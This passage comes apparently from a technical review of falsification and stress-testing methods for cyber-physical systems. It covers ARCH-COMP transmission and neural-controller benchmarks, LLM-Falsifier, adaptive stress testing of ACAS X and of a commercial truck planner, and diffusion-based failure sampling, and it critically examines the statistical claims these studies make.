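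They work through two inputs, both without braking. With full throttle at the first three control points and none afterwards, the speed reaches at most 119.6 in the first 20 seconds, so ρ is about +0.4. The third control point is at 16.7 seconds and the fourth at 25, so the throttle is already falling when the 20 seconds end. The car passes 120 shortly afterwards, which the rule allows. With full throttle throughout, the car reaches 120.2 at 20 seconds, so ρ is about −0.2 and the input is a counterexample.

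Full throttle with no braking is presumably as fast as the car can go, so the car can break the rule by at most 0.2, and the failing inputs fill only a tiny corner of the search space. Khandait (2025) reports in *ARCH-COMP 2025* that uniform random sampling missed that corner in all ten of its runs in the 2025 competition, with up to 1,500 simulations each. Trying only extreme values would work much better. The car breaks the rule whenever the first four throttle points are at 100 and the first two brake points are at 0, because the other four points then affect only what happens after the violation. Setting every point to its maximum or minimum by coin toss gets those six right one time in 64 on average.

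### How the tools choose the next input

S-TaLiRo and Breach, two toolboxes from around 2010, established the usual method of simulating an input, computing its robustness and using an optimiser to choose the next input. Many later tools build on them. The table shows how five tools and random sampling performed on three rules in 2025. AT51 requires the car to stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. AT6a requires the speed to stay below 35 for the first four seconds if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds. Each entry gives the number of successful runs out of ten and, in brackets, the mean number of simulations in those runs.

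| Tool and method | Speed (AT1) | First gear (AT51) | Speed at low rpm (AT6a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random sampling | 0 | 1 (923) | 10 (74) |
| ATheNA, simulated annealing | 0 | 4 (340) | 10 (201) |
| Ψ-TaLiRo, Bayesian optimisation | 0 | 0 | 10 (187) |
| ForeSee, tree search | 5 (406) | 10 (15) | 10 (57) |
| ARIsTEO, linear approximation | 0 | 0 | 5 (24) |
| FReaK, Koopman approximation | 10 (4.8) | 10 (8.7) | 10 (7.4) |

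*Simulated annealing* starts from one input and repeatedly proposes a random change to it. If the change lowers the robustness, the search accepts it. If the change raises the robustness by Δ, the search accepts it with probability e^(−βΔ), which lets it escape a local minimum. The algorithm usually increases β over time, which makes it less likely to accept a rise. For a rise of 1, the probability is 37% when β = 1 and less than 1% when β = 5. Corso and colleagues describe a "hit and run" method for keeping proposals within the limits. It picks a random direction, calculates how far the search can go before reaching a limit, and draws a step from that range.

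This works badly near a corner, where most directions move at least one pedal the wrong way. ATheNA adds a hint that its developers write after studying the model. For AT1, the hint correctly rewards high throttle for 17 seconds and little braking. ATheNA still found no violation in any of its ten runs, probably because getting close to the right inputs isn't enough when the margin is 0.2.

*Evolutionary algorithms* keep a population of inputs, combine the best ones and mutate the results. CMA-ES, a popular variant, draws each generation from a normal distribution, then shifts and reshapes that distribution towards the inputs with the lowest robustness. It uses only the ranking of the inputs, so it copes well with the kinks that appear when the minimum in ρ jumps from one moment to another. It has more difficulty with flat stretches, which arise because the gear is a whole number and a slightly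 different throttle usually produces the same sequence of gears, and therefore the same robustness. If a whole generation ties, the algorithm has no basis for selection. Simulated annealing also has difficulty on flat stretches, where it accepts every move and so moves at random.

*Bayesian optimisation* fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to all the robustness values so far. The model predicts the robustness of each untried input and gives an uncertainty for the prediction. The tool next simulates an input whose robustness is likely to be low, or uncertain enough that it could be low, and then refits the model. This suits simulations that take a lot of computation, but standard versions assume that robustness varies smoothly, and kinks and plateaus violate that assumption. Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural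 ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, add that these methods scale poorly as the number of inputs grows. Ψ-TaLiRo's zeros also reflect a smaller simulation budget, since it shared 1,500 simulations among all ten transmission rules.

*Tree search* can build a run piece by piece. A rapidly exploring random tree saves the states that the simulation has reached and extends the run from one of them, so that many runs share a beginning. This requires a simulator that can restart from a saved state. ForeSee instead searches a tree made from the parts of the rule, to deal with signals on different scales. AT6a shows the problem. "If A then B" is the same as "not A or B", so its robustness is

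ρ = max(top rpm − 3,000, 35 − top speed in the first four seconds).

If the engine peaks at 3,400 rpm and the car reaches 30 in the first four seconds, ρ is the larger of 400 (from the engine speed) and 5 (from the car's speed). The car's speed has no effect on ρ until the engine is within 5 rpm of its limit. An optimiser will therefore lower the engine speed, which tends to slow the car down, but a failure requires a fast car at low revs. ForeSee picks one part of the rule at a time, lowers its value with CMA-ES, and gradually favours the parts where this works.

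ForeSee let the pedals jump from one value to another, which makes its results look better than they are. In the competition's second track, which allows such inputs, random sampling needs on average only 21 simulations for the first-gear rule and 157 for AT6a. ForeSee needed 15 and 57, so its improvement over random sampling is small on the first-gear rule but clear on AT6a.

The last two tools in the table, ARIsTEO and FReaK, learn an approximation of the car model, search the approximation for a failure, and simulate the resulting input on the original model. If the original model passes, the tool adds the run to its data, refits the approximation and searches again. ARIsTEO uses a simple linear model. FReaK uses a technique from Koopman operator theory. It computes up to 20 functions of the car's state, chosen so that they evolve roughly linearly even though the car does not. Because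 the resulting model is linear, FReaK can calculate which states the car can reach and use an integer-programming solver to find the run through those states with the lowest robustness.

FReaK was the only tool in the table to find violations of all three rules in every run. It learns from the whole course of each simulation, whereas the optimisers above use only one number per simulation. Its weakness, as Kötz and colleagues point out, is that a nonlinear system may have no finite set of functions that evolve exactly linearly. Checking candidate failures on the real model removes false alarms, but a failure that the approximation misses may take many rounds to find.

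### A language model as the optimiser

None of these tools makes use of the fact that one input is called "throttle". In September 2026, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues introduced LLM-Falsifier, which replaces the optimiser with a language model:

1. A program extracts the names and limits of the inputs from the simulator's files, and the name of the output from the rule, and writes them into a prompt.
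2. The language model replies with ten numbers.
3. The simulator runs them, and a monitor computes the robustness.
4. If the robustness is negative, the search stops. Otherwise the result goes into the prompt, which keeps the ten latest attempts, and the model tries again.

The full prompt also includes the output signal over time and the *critical time*, the moment that determines the robustness. In the near miss above, the critical time is 20 seconds, when the speed is 119.6. To measure the effect of each addition, the researchers tested four versions of the prompt with a small model, gpt-5-nano, and a limit of 100 simulations per run. CC5 is a rule about the distances between five cars following one another.

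| Information in the prompt | AT1 | AT6a | CC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input limits and past robustness values | 9 (25.2) | 7 (42.6) | 10 (12.0) |
| Plus the rule and signal names | 10 (1.4) | 9 (33.9) | 5 (59.0) |
| Plus the output over time | 10 (1.4) | 10 (15.3) | 4 (49.5) |
| Plus the critical time | 10 (1.2) | 10 (9.7) | 7 (29.0) |

For the speed rule, the names are nearly all that matters. Feedback from earlier runs helps more on AT6a, which requires a balance between speed and revs. On CC5, the extra information made the search worse.

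Even when the prompt contained no names and did not state the rule, the language model found inputs that broke the speed rule in nine runs out of ten, whereas random sampling had found none in thousands of simulations. This is likely because language models often propose round or extreme numbers, such as 0 and 100, and the failure occurs in a corner of the input space, where the inputs are at their limits. If so, part of the language model's advantage over random sampling does not come from understanding cars.

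For the main comparison, the researchers used the stronger gpt-5-mini and ranked tools by the number of successful runs, then by the mean number of simulations. LLM-Falsifier came first on 14 of 21 rules against the 2025 competitors, including two ties. It broke six rules on the first simulation in every run: the speed rule, an engine-speed rule, two rules about following cars, one about a levitating magnet and one about an F-16 avoiding the ground. The researchers call this nearly impossible for a purely numerical method because it has no information before its first simulation. But in their results table, FReaK does the same on the F-16 rule, and random sampling breaks three of the other five rules in 8 to 15 simulations on average.

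Some of the 14 wins are also too narrow to be reliable. If every simulation had the same chance of success, a mean over ten runs would have a standard error of about 32%. ForeSee's mean on AT6a rose from 57 simulations in 2025 to 108 in 2026, although the benchmark had not changed. LLM-Falsifier's mean of 4.8 against FReaK's 5.9 on AT6c, a variant of AT6a, is therefore weak evidence that LLM-Falsifier needs fewer simulations. Its 9 against 110 on CCx, another rule about following cars, is much stronger evidence.

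*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) includes two newcomers relevant to this result. CRLFal, which uses reinforcement learning, needed 4.5 simulations on CC5, compared with LLM-Falsifier's 17.1. GLLMPro, another tool built on a language model, competed in the track where the pedals can jump. Like LLM-Falsifier, it found violations of the speed and engine-speed rules on the first simulation every time. But it needed more simulations than random sampling on the first-gear rule (36 against 21) and the equivalent fourth-gear rule (161 against 48).

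In its own track, LLM-Falsifier with gpt-5-mini never found a violation of either of those gear rules. With the open-source model gpt-oss-20b, it found a violation of the fourth-gear rule in one run out of ten. Its developers attribute the difficulty to the flat robustness. They say the method is also limited by its dependence on meaningful signal names and by its running time. Each attempt on the transmission model took 82 seconds on average with gpt-5-mini, so the method makes most sense when a simulation is slow or expensive. The developers could not see gpt-5-mini's full reasoning, so the explanation they print for the speed rule, "Need high throttle and low brake to exceed 120 speed", comes from gpt-oss-20b.

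### Knowledge of cars or memory of the benchmark

The paper does not list as a limitation that the language model may have seen the benchmarks in training. Hoxha, Abbas and Fainekos published the transmission rules in 2015, and the competition has published results for years. Its reports include ATheNA's hints, which describe what tends to break each rule. The 2025 report came out after the GPT-5 models, so they can't have been trained on it, but they could have been trained on earlier publications.

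The names experiment doesn't show whether adding "throttle" and "brake" to the prompt would help the model reason about cars or lead it to recall a benchmark it has seen. *When Names Disappear* (2025) found the second effect in programming tasks, where language models sometimes repeated a memorised output even after the researchers changed the input. Hiding the variable names sharply reduced this, often to zero.

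The pattern of successes suggests that LLM-Falsifier relied mostly on general knowledge. Anyone who knows what a throttle does could break the speed rule at the first attempt without having seen the benchmark. The first-gear rule is a better test of memory, since its failing inputs are hard to guess and ATheNA's hint for it specifies throttle values of 35%, then 0%, then 50%. LLM-Falsifier failed on that rule in all ten runs, which is evidence against simple recall of published answers, although the language model may still have benefited from familiarity with the transmission model. Reversing the throttle scale, so that 0 means full power, and explaining the change in the prompt would help separate reasoning from recall, because only a language model that reasons from the description should adapt.

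### Neural-network controllers

Two of the benchmarks contain learned controllers. In one, a neural network moves a levitating magnet to a reference position that the tester varies. The rule NN requires the magnet to settle within two seconds after it strays too far from the reference, and NNβ is the same rule with a wider tolerance. NNx restricts the reference to a narrow range and specifies how the magnet should settle in the first three seconds. In the other, SC, a recurrent neural network controls a steam condenser and must keep the pressure between 87 and 87.5 for the last five seconds of the run.

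| Rule | Random sampling | FReaK | FalConN | LLM-Falsifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN | 10 (38.6) | 10 (2.0) | 10 (3.0) | 1 (97) |
| NNβ | not tested | 10 (30.9) | 10 (2.4) | 0 |
| NNx | not tested | 10 (192.3) | 6 (4.8) | 10 (1.0) |
| SC | not tested | 10 (45.1) | not tested | 0 |

Random sampling and FReaK could use up to 1,500 simulations per run, LLM-Falsifier up to 100, and FalConN up to 10. LLM-Falsifier's developers list random sampling as unsuccessful on the last three rules, but according to Khandait, the 2025 competition did not test random sampling on those rules.

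FalConN, by Kötz and colleagues, also searches using a learned approximation of the system, as FReaK does. It first trains a neural ODE, a small neural network that predicts how fast the magnet's position and velocity change. Symbolic regression, an automated search for formulas, then replaces the network with a short equation. An optimal-control solver can use this equation to calculate exactly how each change to the reference affects the robustness, and adjust the whole signal at once. As with FReaK, a violation counts only if the real system fails too. If it doesn't, FalConN adds the new run to the training data.

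The solver needs smooth functions, so FalConN replaces the maximum of a₁, …, aₘ with

(1/k) ln(e^(ka₁) + … + e^(kaₘ)),

and the minimum with a similar expression. The formula approaches the true maximum as k grows. If all m values are equal, it is too high by ln(m)/k. FalConN uses k = 2, so with a hundred equal values the error is 2.3. That could hide a violation as narrow as the 0.2 in the speed rule, or suggest one that does not exist. The final simulation guards only against the latter.

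FalConN's low numbers on NN and NNβ are not directly comparable with the others, because it found failures by changing the reference so often that the magnet never had time to settle. The competition's first track requires at least three seconds between jumps, and its second allows only three constant segments, but FalConN could choose a new value every 0.2 seconds. An engineer might reasonably respond to such a failure by changing the rule instead of the controller.

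LLM-Falsifier's perfect score on NNx is also puzzling, because even gpt-5-nano broke this rule on the first simulation in every run, using the prompt with no names and no rule. The model could not have used the rule to choose its input. A default guess, such as the middle of the allowed range, may break the rule in that set-up, in which case we can learn little about language models from the result. That would not explain why FReaK needed 192 simulations, unless the two teams set up the rule differently.

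For the steam condenser, the result depends on the tool. FReaK found a violation of the rule in all ten runs in 2025. It didn't take part in 2026, and none of the tools that tried the rule that year found a violation. Someone who looked only at the 2026 results might conclude that the controller was safe.

### When a search finds nothing

With gpt-5-mini, LLM-Falsifier ran 1,000 simulations on each of four rules (the two gear rules, NNβ, and SC) without finding a failure, while FReaK found violations of all four in every run. A failed search therefore shows only that one method did not find a failure within its simulation limit. The 3/n rule does not apply to the 1,000 simulations because they were not independent random draws.

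The ten random-sampling runs on the speed rule total 15,000 independent simulations without a failure, so with 95% confidence, at most 0.02% of uniformly drawn inputs break the rule. The counterexample at full throttle is consistent with this limit. But the limit applies only to uniformly drawn inputs, and drivers don't choose pedal positions that way. If one driver in a thousand floors the throttle from a standstill for 20 seconds, the failure probability in use is at least 0.1%, five times the limit.

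The choice of input space also affects the failure rate. With smooth pedal movements, random sampling found a violation of the first-gear rule once in about 14,400 simulations. When the pedals could jump, it took about 20 simulations on average, a failure rate about 700 times higher for the same car and rule.

Some methods try to draw conclusions about untested inputs. Corso and colleagues describe coverage measures, such as the size of the largest gap between tested inputs. Keeping the gaps small in ten dimensions requires many tests. A grid with only five values per control point has 9.8 million points. Part-X, a relative of Bayesian optimisation within Ψ-TaLiRo, divides the input space into regions and estimates what share of it fails. For CCx, its 95% limits on that share were both zero, even though nine of its ten runs had found a failure. Khandait and colleagues report these limits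 without analysing them. The failing region was probably too small for the fitted model to capture, so the reliability of such limits depends on the model's accuracy.

A stronger conclusion requires bounds that hold for every input in a region. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) computes such bounds for control programs. It follows the program's possible branches over time and uses a neural-network model of the physical system to bound the robustness of each group of behaviours. If the lower bound is positive, the group is safe and the search can skip it. If every group had a positive lower bound, this would prove the system safe, provided the assumed limit on the network's error was correct. The method needs the controller's code, so it doesn't work on a black box.

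If a search of a black-box system finds no violation, a tester can still do a separate set of random runs. The tester has to fix the number of runs and the base distribution in advance. If none of these runs fails, the 3/n rule gives a valid upper limit on the failure probability, where n counts only the random runs, not the earlier simulations from the search.

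## Looking for likely collisions in a commercial truck's driving software

In the transmission benchmark, any input that broke the rule counted as a success, however strange the driving. An engineer with limited time would rather find the failures that are likely in traffic. *Adaptive stress testing* (AST) adds a base distribution to the search and looks for the most likely failure. Researchers developed AST for aircraft in the 2010s. In July 2026, a team from Stanford and the trucking company Torc Robotics published the first test of AST on commercial driving software.

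### Origins in aircraft collision avoidance

Airliners carry a system that detects nearby aircraft and instructs the pilots to climb or descend. In the 2010s, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was developing ACAS X to replace the existing system, TCAS. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a search of ACAS X prototypes for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

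In their method, a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error, chooses the disturbance at each step of a simulated encounter. For ACAS X, the disturbances were the pilots' own turns, climbs and changes of speed. A statistical model fitted to radar records of American airspace gave the probability density of each one. The agent's reward has three parts:

- While the encounter continues, it receives the logarithm of the density of each disturbance it chooses.
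- If the encounter ends in a near-collision, it receives a fixed bonus, which can be zero.
- If the encounter ends safely, it loses an amount equal to the closest distance between the aircraft.

The logarithms sum to the log density of the whole sequence. If the bonus and the penalty are far enough apart, the agent earns the most reward by causing a near-collision through the most likely sequence possible. The distance penalty matters most before the agent has found any failure, because it separates encounters that were nearly dangerous from those that were not.

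The FAA supplied ACAS X as a compiled program with a hidden internal state. Lee and colleagues therefore let the agent choose only the seed of the random number generator at each step of the simulation. The same seeds always reproduce the same encounter, so the agent could return to a promising situation by replaying them. The agent used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of choices and spends most of its simulations on the branches with the best results so far and a few on branches it has rarely tried.

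The search found near-collisions from 18 of 100 starting situations with two aircraft and 25 of 100 with three. Crude Monte Carlo found none in the same computing time. In several two-aircraft cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the simulated pilots took to respond, so obeying the instruction brought the aircraft closer together. In some three-aircraft cases, all three received conflicting messages from one another and followed the same climb rate. The ACAS X team already knew about this rare fault and was working on it.

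The 18% is the share of starting situations from which the search succeeded, and it does not measure the risk in flight. In nearly 6 million simulated encounters from the same airspace model, a later prototype had a near-collision probability of 1.7 in 10,000, compared with 2.2 in 10,000 for TCAS. The standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X in September 2018, and the stress tests were part of the case for certification.

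Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) applied the method to cars in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*. They had an agent control pedestrians and sensor noise at a crosswalk, and replaced the tree search with a neural network that needed less than 1% as many simulation steps in their hardest scenarios. They tested the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a simple formula for following the vehicle ahead. It remained unclear whether the method would work on a commercial vehicle's much more robust software.

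### A truck and a car at the wrong position

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested Torc's planner, the part of the software that decides where the truck should go. Torc belongs to Daimler Truck and planned to start selling self-driving trucks in 2027, according to Torc's *The collaboration aims to advance autonomous trucking safety through cutting-edge AI research* (2025). Torc funded the study, and three of its employees are co-authors.

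In the test scenario, a car cuts in front of the truck on a highway. The planner receives the car's simulated position with an error added at every time step, and these errors are the disturbances. The planner, which is not a neural network, generates candidate paths, ranks them by a hierarchy of rules and then optimises the chosen one. Torc uses machine learning for perception, but in this test the added errors replace the perception software. The study therefore measures how well the planner handles perception errors, not how often the perception software makes them.

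Under the base distribution, each error is normal with mean zero. Its standard deviation grows with the distance to the car, x metres ahead and y metres to the side:

σₓ = 0.02x + 1 and σᵧ = 0.00625y + 0.2.

For a car 50 metres ahead in the next lane, the typical error is 2 metres lengthwise and about 22 centimetres sideways.

The agent's reward follows the aircraft version closely. At each step it receives log p(a), where p(a) is the density of the error it has just added. A collision ends the run with no further reward or penalty. A run that ends without a collision costs

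α + c × (closest distance to the nearest vehicle),

with α = 5,000 and c = 1,000 in the main experiment. If the vehicles came within 2 metres of each other, for example, the penalty is 7,000. These constants determine how improbable an error sequence the agent will accept in exchange for a crash. In preliminary trials, 96% of runs ended in a collision with α at 10,000, but only 45% with α at 500.

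The agent learns with the algorithm from *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), which trains two kinds of neural network. The actor takes the state of the simulation as input and outputs a probability distribution for the next error. The critic predicts the total reward that will follow. Training shifts the actor towards errors with a high predicted reward, and a bonus for randomness keeps it from settling on one choice too early. The algorithm also trains repeatedly on stored steps from earlier runs, which is useful when each simulation takes most of a minute.

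### Diffusion-based failure sampling

Warner and colleagues also tried a method meant to produce a variety of failures. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, introduced it under the name DiFS. It uses a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators. Training starts from real examples, here sequences of position errors, and blurs each one in many small steps:

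xₖ = √(1 − βₖ) xₖ₋₁ + √βₖ z,

where z is fresh random noise and βₖ sets how much of it to add. After enough steps, nothing of the original remains. The network learns to reverse each step, so it can turn pure noise into a new sequence that resembles the examples. It also takes a robustness value as input, which lets the tester ask for sequences that bring the vehicles within a given distance of each other.

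For the truck, the procedure was:

1. Draw 500 error sequences from the base distribution and simulate each one.
2. Score each run by the smallest distance between the truck and the nearest vehicle.
3. Keep the 30% of sequences with the smallest distances.
4. Train the diffusion model on them.
5. Draw 500 new sequences from the model, simulate and score them, and train again on the worst 30%.

The procedure resembles multilevel splitting with a neural network in place of the Markov chain. DiFS has no equivalent of the chain's acceptance rule, which keeps samples consistent with the base distribution. It uses the base distribution only for the initial random draws, and any error the network makes in one round goes into the training data for the next.

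DiFS also had very little data in the truck study. Warner and colleagues had a limit on total simulation time and trained DiFS on 1,000 simulations. Delecki and colleagues had used 10,000 per round and up to 100,000 in total, and on their two hardest problems about two-thirds of the resulting samples were failures.

### What the searches found

After training, Warner and colleagues ran each method again and compared the results with crude Monte Carlo.

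| | Crude Monte Carlo | AST | DiFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Share ending in a collision | 0 | 94.6% | about 3% |
| Average log-probability | – | −2,870 | −1,491 |
| Typical closing speed at impact (metres per second) | – | 12.8 | 10.7 |
| Computing cost per collision | – | $0.02 | $0.52 |

The study's severity scores are averages of the squared speed difference. Their square roots give closing speeds of 46 and 39 kilometres an hour, so these were serious crashes.

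The costs cover only the rental of one graphics processor at $1.20 an hour and leave out training. With the 1,000 training runs included, finding a collision cost about 1.5 cents with AST and 61 cents with DiFS. AST also needed tuning. The researchers tried 15 settings with 300 runs each, and two of the learning rates produced collisions in only 3% of runs. These 4,500 simulations are more than twice the crude Monte Carlo budget, so AST's efficiency advantage is smaller than it appears in the table, though still large because crude Monte Carlo found no collisions.

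The trained AST agent also caused a collision in all 200 runs after the researchers moved the cut-in 5 metres closer or farther away, so it had learned something more general than a fixed list of errors for one scenario.

DiFS produced nine collisions and ten near misses. In a near miss, the vehicles were less than 1.5 seconds from colliding at their current speeds. Warner and colleagues classed four of the collisions as unavoidable, because the truck would have had to brake harder than its maximum of 7 metres per second squared. They attributed the other five to the planner.

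This split is a weak guide to blame. On average, the required braking exceeded the limit only 0.23 seconds before impact. Until then, by the same measure, the truck could still have stopped in time, so a planner that reacted earlier might have prevented the "unavoidable" crashes too. Stopping from a closing speed v within a gap d takes a deceleration of v²/(2d), which grows without bound as the gap shrinks. At 10 metres per second, it passes the limit of 7 metres per second squared when the gap is about 7 metres, so every straight rear-end crash at that speed would count as unavoidable. In the five crashes attributed to the planner, the car presumably came in from the side and counted as an obstacle ahead only very late.

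### Why 94.6% and 3% are not crash rates

Both percentages come from programs that selected the errors to cause a crash, so neither measures how often the truck would crash under the base distribution.

The percentage of crashes among a model's samples can be very different from the true crash rate. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models to cause crashes at a simulated intersection and measured the true crash rates with up to 707 million crude simulations per scenario. When the other car came from the south, the true rate was 1.45 in a million, but 21% of the model's samples were crashes. When it came from the north, the true rate was about 500 times higher, at 757 in a million, but only 0.5% of the samples were crashes.

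Estimating a failure probability from such samples would require importance weights, which Warner and colleagues do not calculate, despite their title. Even with weights, the estimate could be too low if the samples miss some failures. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) links finding failures more closely to estimating their probability. Its diffusion sampler in theory matches optimal importance sampling when the system is deterministic.

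The only direct evidence about the truck's crash rate comes from the 2,000 crude runs, none of which ended in a crash. By the 3/n rule, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability is 0.15%. The IDM crashed in 40.1% of crude runs, so the commercial planner is at least 260 times less likely to crash in this test. Warner and colleagues take the absence of crashes as a sign of high reliability, but 0.15% would still mean one crash in every 670 such cut-ins, too high a rate for a haulier to accept. The limit also applies only to this scenario with these errors.

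The engineers could afford more crude runs. The 2,000 runs took 26 hours, or about 47 seconds each, and cost $31. Lowering the limit to one in 100,000 would take 300,000 runs without a crash, which would cost about $4,700 before any simulator fees. That is 164 days on one processor, but many could run in parallel. If some runs ended in a crash, the engineers would have their first direct estimate of the crash rate and a set of typical failures to compare with the ones the searches found.

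### How likely the crashes were

Warner and colleagues report that DiFS found the most likely failures, with likelihoods similar to those of ordinary Monte Carlo runs. The comparison has two problems, so it doesn't establish that the crashes needed nothing unusual.

Total log-probabilities are hard to compare between runs of different lengths. With the car 50 metres ahead in the next lane, an ordinary pair of errors adds about −2 to the log-probability. Ordinary noise therefore totals about −800 after 400 steps and −1,600 after 800, although it is no more unusual in the longer run. The researchers point out that their totals for crude runs cover the whole simulation, while those for crashes stop at the collision. If a crash halfway through has the same total as a complete crude run, its errors must have been much less likely per step. The reward has the same flaw, because an agent that crashes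 early avoids the penalties for all the remaining steps. It would be fairer to compare each crash with ordinary noise over the same number of steps.

The other problem would remain even then, because a sequence's density does not measure how probable that kind of sequence is. Take 100 independent sideways errors with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres. In an ordinary sequence, some errors point left and some right, and their squares, in units of the variance, add up to about 100. If every error is exactly 20 centimetres to the left, the squares also add up to 100, so the two sequences have about the same density. But the average of 100 independent errors has a standard deviation of only 2 centimetres, and the chance that it reaches 20 is about 10⁻²³. A crash caused by a steady offset can therefore have the same log-probability as ordinary noise, even though independent errors would almost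 never produce such an offset.

AST is supposed to find the most likely failure, but the log-probabilities suggest that it did not. Its crashes had an average log-probability of −2,870, compared with −1,491 for those from DiFS. Differences in length could explain part of this gap. However, Warner and colleagues also found that the agent pushed the car's apparent position to the right before the collision, when only errors to the left were needed. Needless errors lower the log-probability, so the agent had not found the most likely crash.

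### Noise as an upper limit

Measuring the real errors of a truck's sensors is expensive, and the results apply only to that hardware. Warner and colleagues instead treat their noise model as a limit that any acceptable sensor must stay within. They argue that such a sensor produces smaller errors than the model does, so the truck should be at least as safe as in the simulation.

Small errors are not enough to support this argument. A normal distribution has no maximum, so the limit can apply only to the typical size of the errors, and errors of the same size are far more dangerous when they all point the same way, as in the first cut-in example. A badly aligned camera that is always 20 centimetres off would meet a requirement on typical error size, but every trip would have the kind of offset that is practically impossible under the noise model.

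*Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) lists three common kinds of perception error: sudden jumps, measurement noise and bounded bias. The truck study models only measurement noise. Perception software can also stop detecting a vehicle. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) represents this with a two-state Markov chain, in which a vehicle missed in one frame can stay undetected for several more. In FleetOwner's *Torc joins Stanford to make autonomous trucks safer* (2025), Jerry Lopez of Torc, a co-author of the truck study, named blocked cameras, fog, dust and rain as reasons for the tests. These conditions tend to last for more than one reading.

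The argument also assumes that smaller errors are always safer. This is plausible on the whole but not guaranteed, because an error that makes the car look closer than it is may cause the truck to brake earlier.

### Collapse onto one failure pattern

Warner and colleagues found that AST was prone to *mode collapse*, in which all the failures follow a similar pattern. This happens because, once the agent has found a way to cause crashes, it earns a high reward for repeating it and no reward for looking for another. The randomness bonus in soft actor-critic mostly produces variations on the same crash.

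Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, tested a scenario with two cars and two pedestrians at a crosswalk. In all 25 failures that AST returned, a pedestrian walked up to a car that had already stopped. An engineer can learn almost nothing from these failures, because the car could not have prevented them. The researchers then added a reward for trajectories that differed from earlier failures. With the same number of search iterations, 15 of the 25 failures were still of the old type, but in four the car braked too little for a pedestrian, and in six the second car followed the first too closely.

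They also tried counting a collision only if the car had broken a set of formal driving rules for long enough beforehand. This removed the crashes in which the car was blameless. However, the tester must decide in advance what proper driving is, and a mistake in those rules would hide real failures.

Researchers can measure the collapse on test problems with known answers. Delecki and colleagues used a simulated lunar lander, which fails if it lands outside its pad. They ran 2 billion crude simulations to collect 1,000 genuine failures, then checked what share of these had a generated failure close by. The lander missed the pad in 91% of AST's runs, but those failures covered only 3% of the genuine ones. With DiFS, it missed in 67% of runs and the failures covered 88%. For an F-16's ground-avoidance system, AST covered 0.2% of genuine failures and DiFS 98%.

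Nobody can do this check for the truck, because crude sampling found no genuine failures to compare with. Warner and colleagues describe the DiFS crashes as more diverse, which fits the results on the test problems. But DiFS produced only nine crashes, using a model trained on a hundredth of the data it had for the lander. Wang and colleagues' study used more training than the truck study, and its coverage for cars coming from the west was still only 43%.

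### From crashes to causes

Each crash in the truck study is a list of hundreds of position errors, and an engineer can't tell what went wrong by reading it. To look for common patterns, Warner and colleagues applied *principal component analysis* (PCA) to 300 crashes from the trained AST agent.

PCA calculates the average error sequence, μ. It then finds the pattern along which the crashes vary most, then the pattern at right angles to the first along which they vary next most, and so on. One score for each of the first few patterns then summarises each crash. If the rows of D are the error sequences with the average subtracted, and the columns of V are the first few patterns, the scores are DV. Multiplying the scores by the transpose of V and adding μ turns them back into approximate error sequences.

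The researchers grouped the crashes by their scores into three clusters and converted each cluster back into a typical error sequence, which they call an "eigenfailure". Feeding these sequences to the planner caused a collision in every scenario they tested. The patterns were strongest just before the collision, which suggests that the planner is most sensitive to errors then.

An engineer can use such a sequence as a regression test, to check whether a new version of the planner still crashes. The sequence is less reliable for diagnosing why the crashes happen, because PCA describes how they differ from one another, and a cause they all share ends up in the average. For example, Warner and colleagues conclude that lengthwise errors matter more than sideways ones because they varied more between crashes. But they also report that a crash required errors to the left, presumably because these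 make the car seem to be still in its own lane. The sideways errors may have varied little because the crash depended on them.

Every reconstructed sequence also includes the average, which may be enough to cause a crash by itself. The first three patterns explained only 40% of the variation in the lengthwise errors, so the reconstructions left out much of what distinguished one crash from another, yet the planner still crashed. Running the average alone would show whether the patterns contribute anything. The three clusters are not strong evidence of three different faults either, because the clustering method, K-means, returns as many clusters as the analyst requests.

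Delecki and colleagues had earlier applied PCA to DiFS failures, with results that are easier to interpret. The lunar lander's failures fell into two groups, and the main pattern was a constant offset in its observed position and orientation, which made it drift to one side or the other and miss the pad. The leftward errors in the truck study also suggest a constant offset. Torc's engineers could test this by adding a fixed sideways offset to the car's position and increasing it from run to run until the truck crashes. Each run would need one number instead of hundreds, and they could compare the offset that causes a crash with the alignment errors they measure on real trucks.

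## Estimating the crash probability of a driving system in highway simulation

The search of the truck's planner produced crashes but no crash rate, because the researchers did not weight the crashes. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) had already tried to estimate a rate for an entire driving system in simulated highway traffic. One neural network steered the car from rendered camera images, and another set the throttle from simulated lidar, which measures distances with a laser. The team also tested a lidar-only version, which they used to tune the method. Its simulations ran about 15 times faster because it needed no images.

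### Traffic learned from recordings

Each simulation puts six cars on a 2-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California. The system under test drives one of them, and learned models of human drivers control the other five. The researchers trained these models on NGSim, a public set of traffic recordings from the same road. They used generative adversarial imitation learning, in which two neural networks train against each other. The generator drives a simulated car, the discriminator estimates the probability that its actions came from a human, and the generator's reward rises with that probability. Because the generator practises in simulation, it also learns to handle situations that are not in the recordings, where a network that only copies recorded actions does badly.

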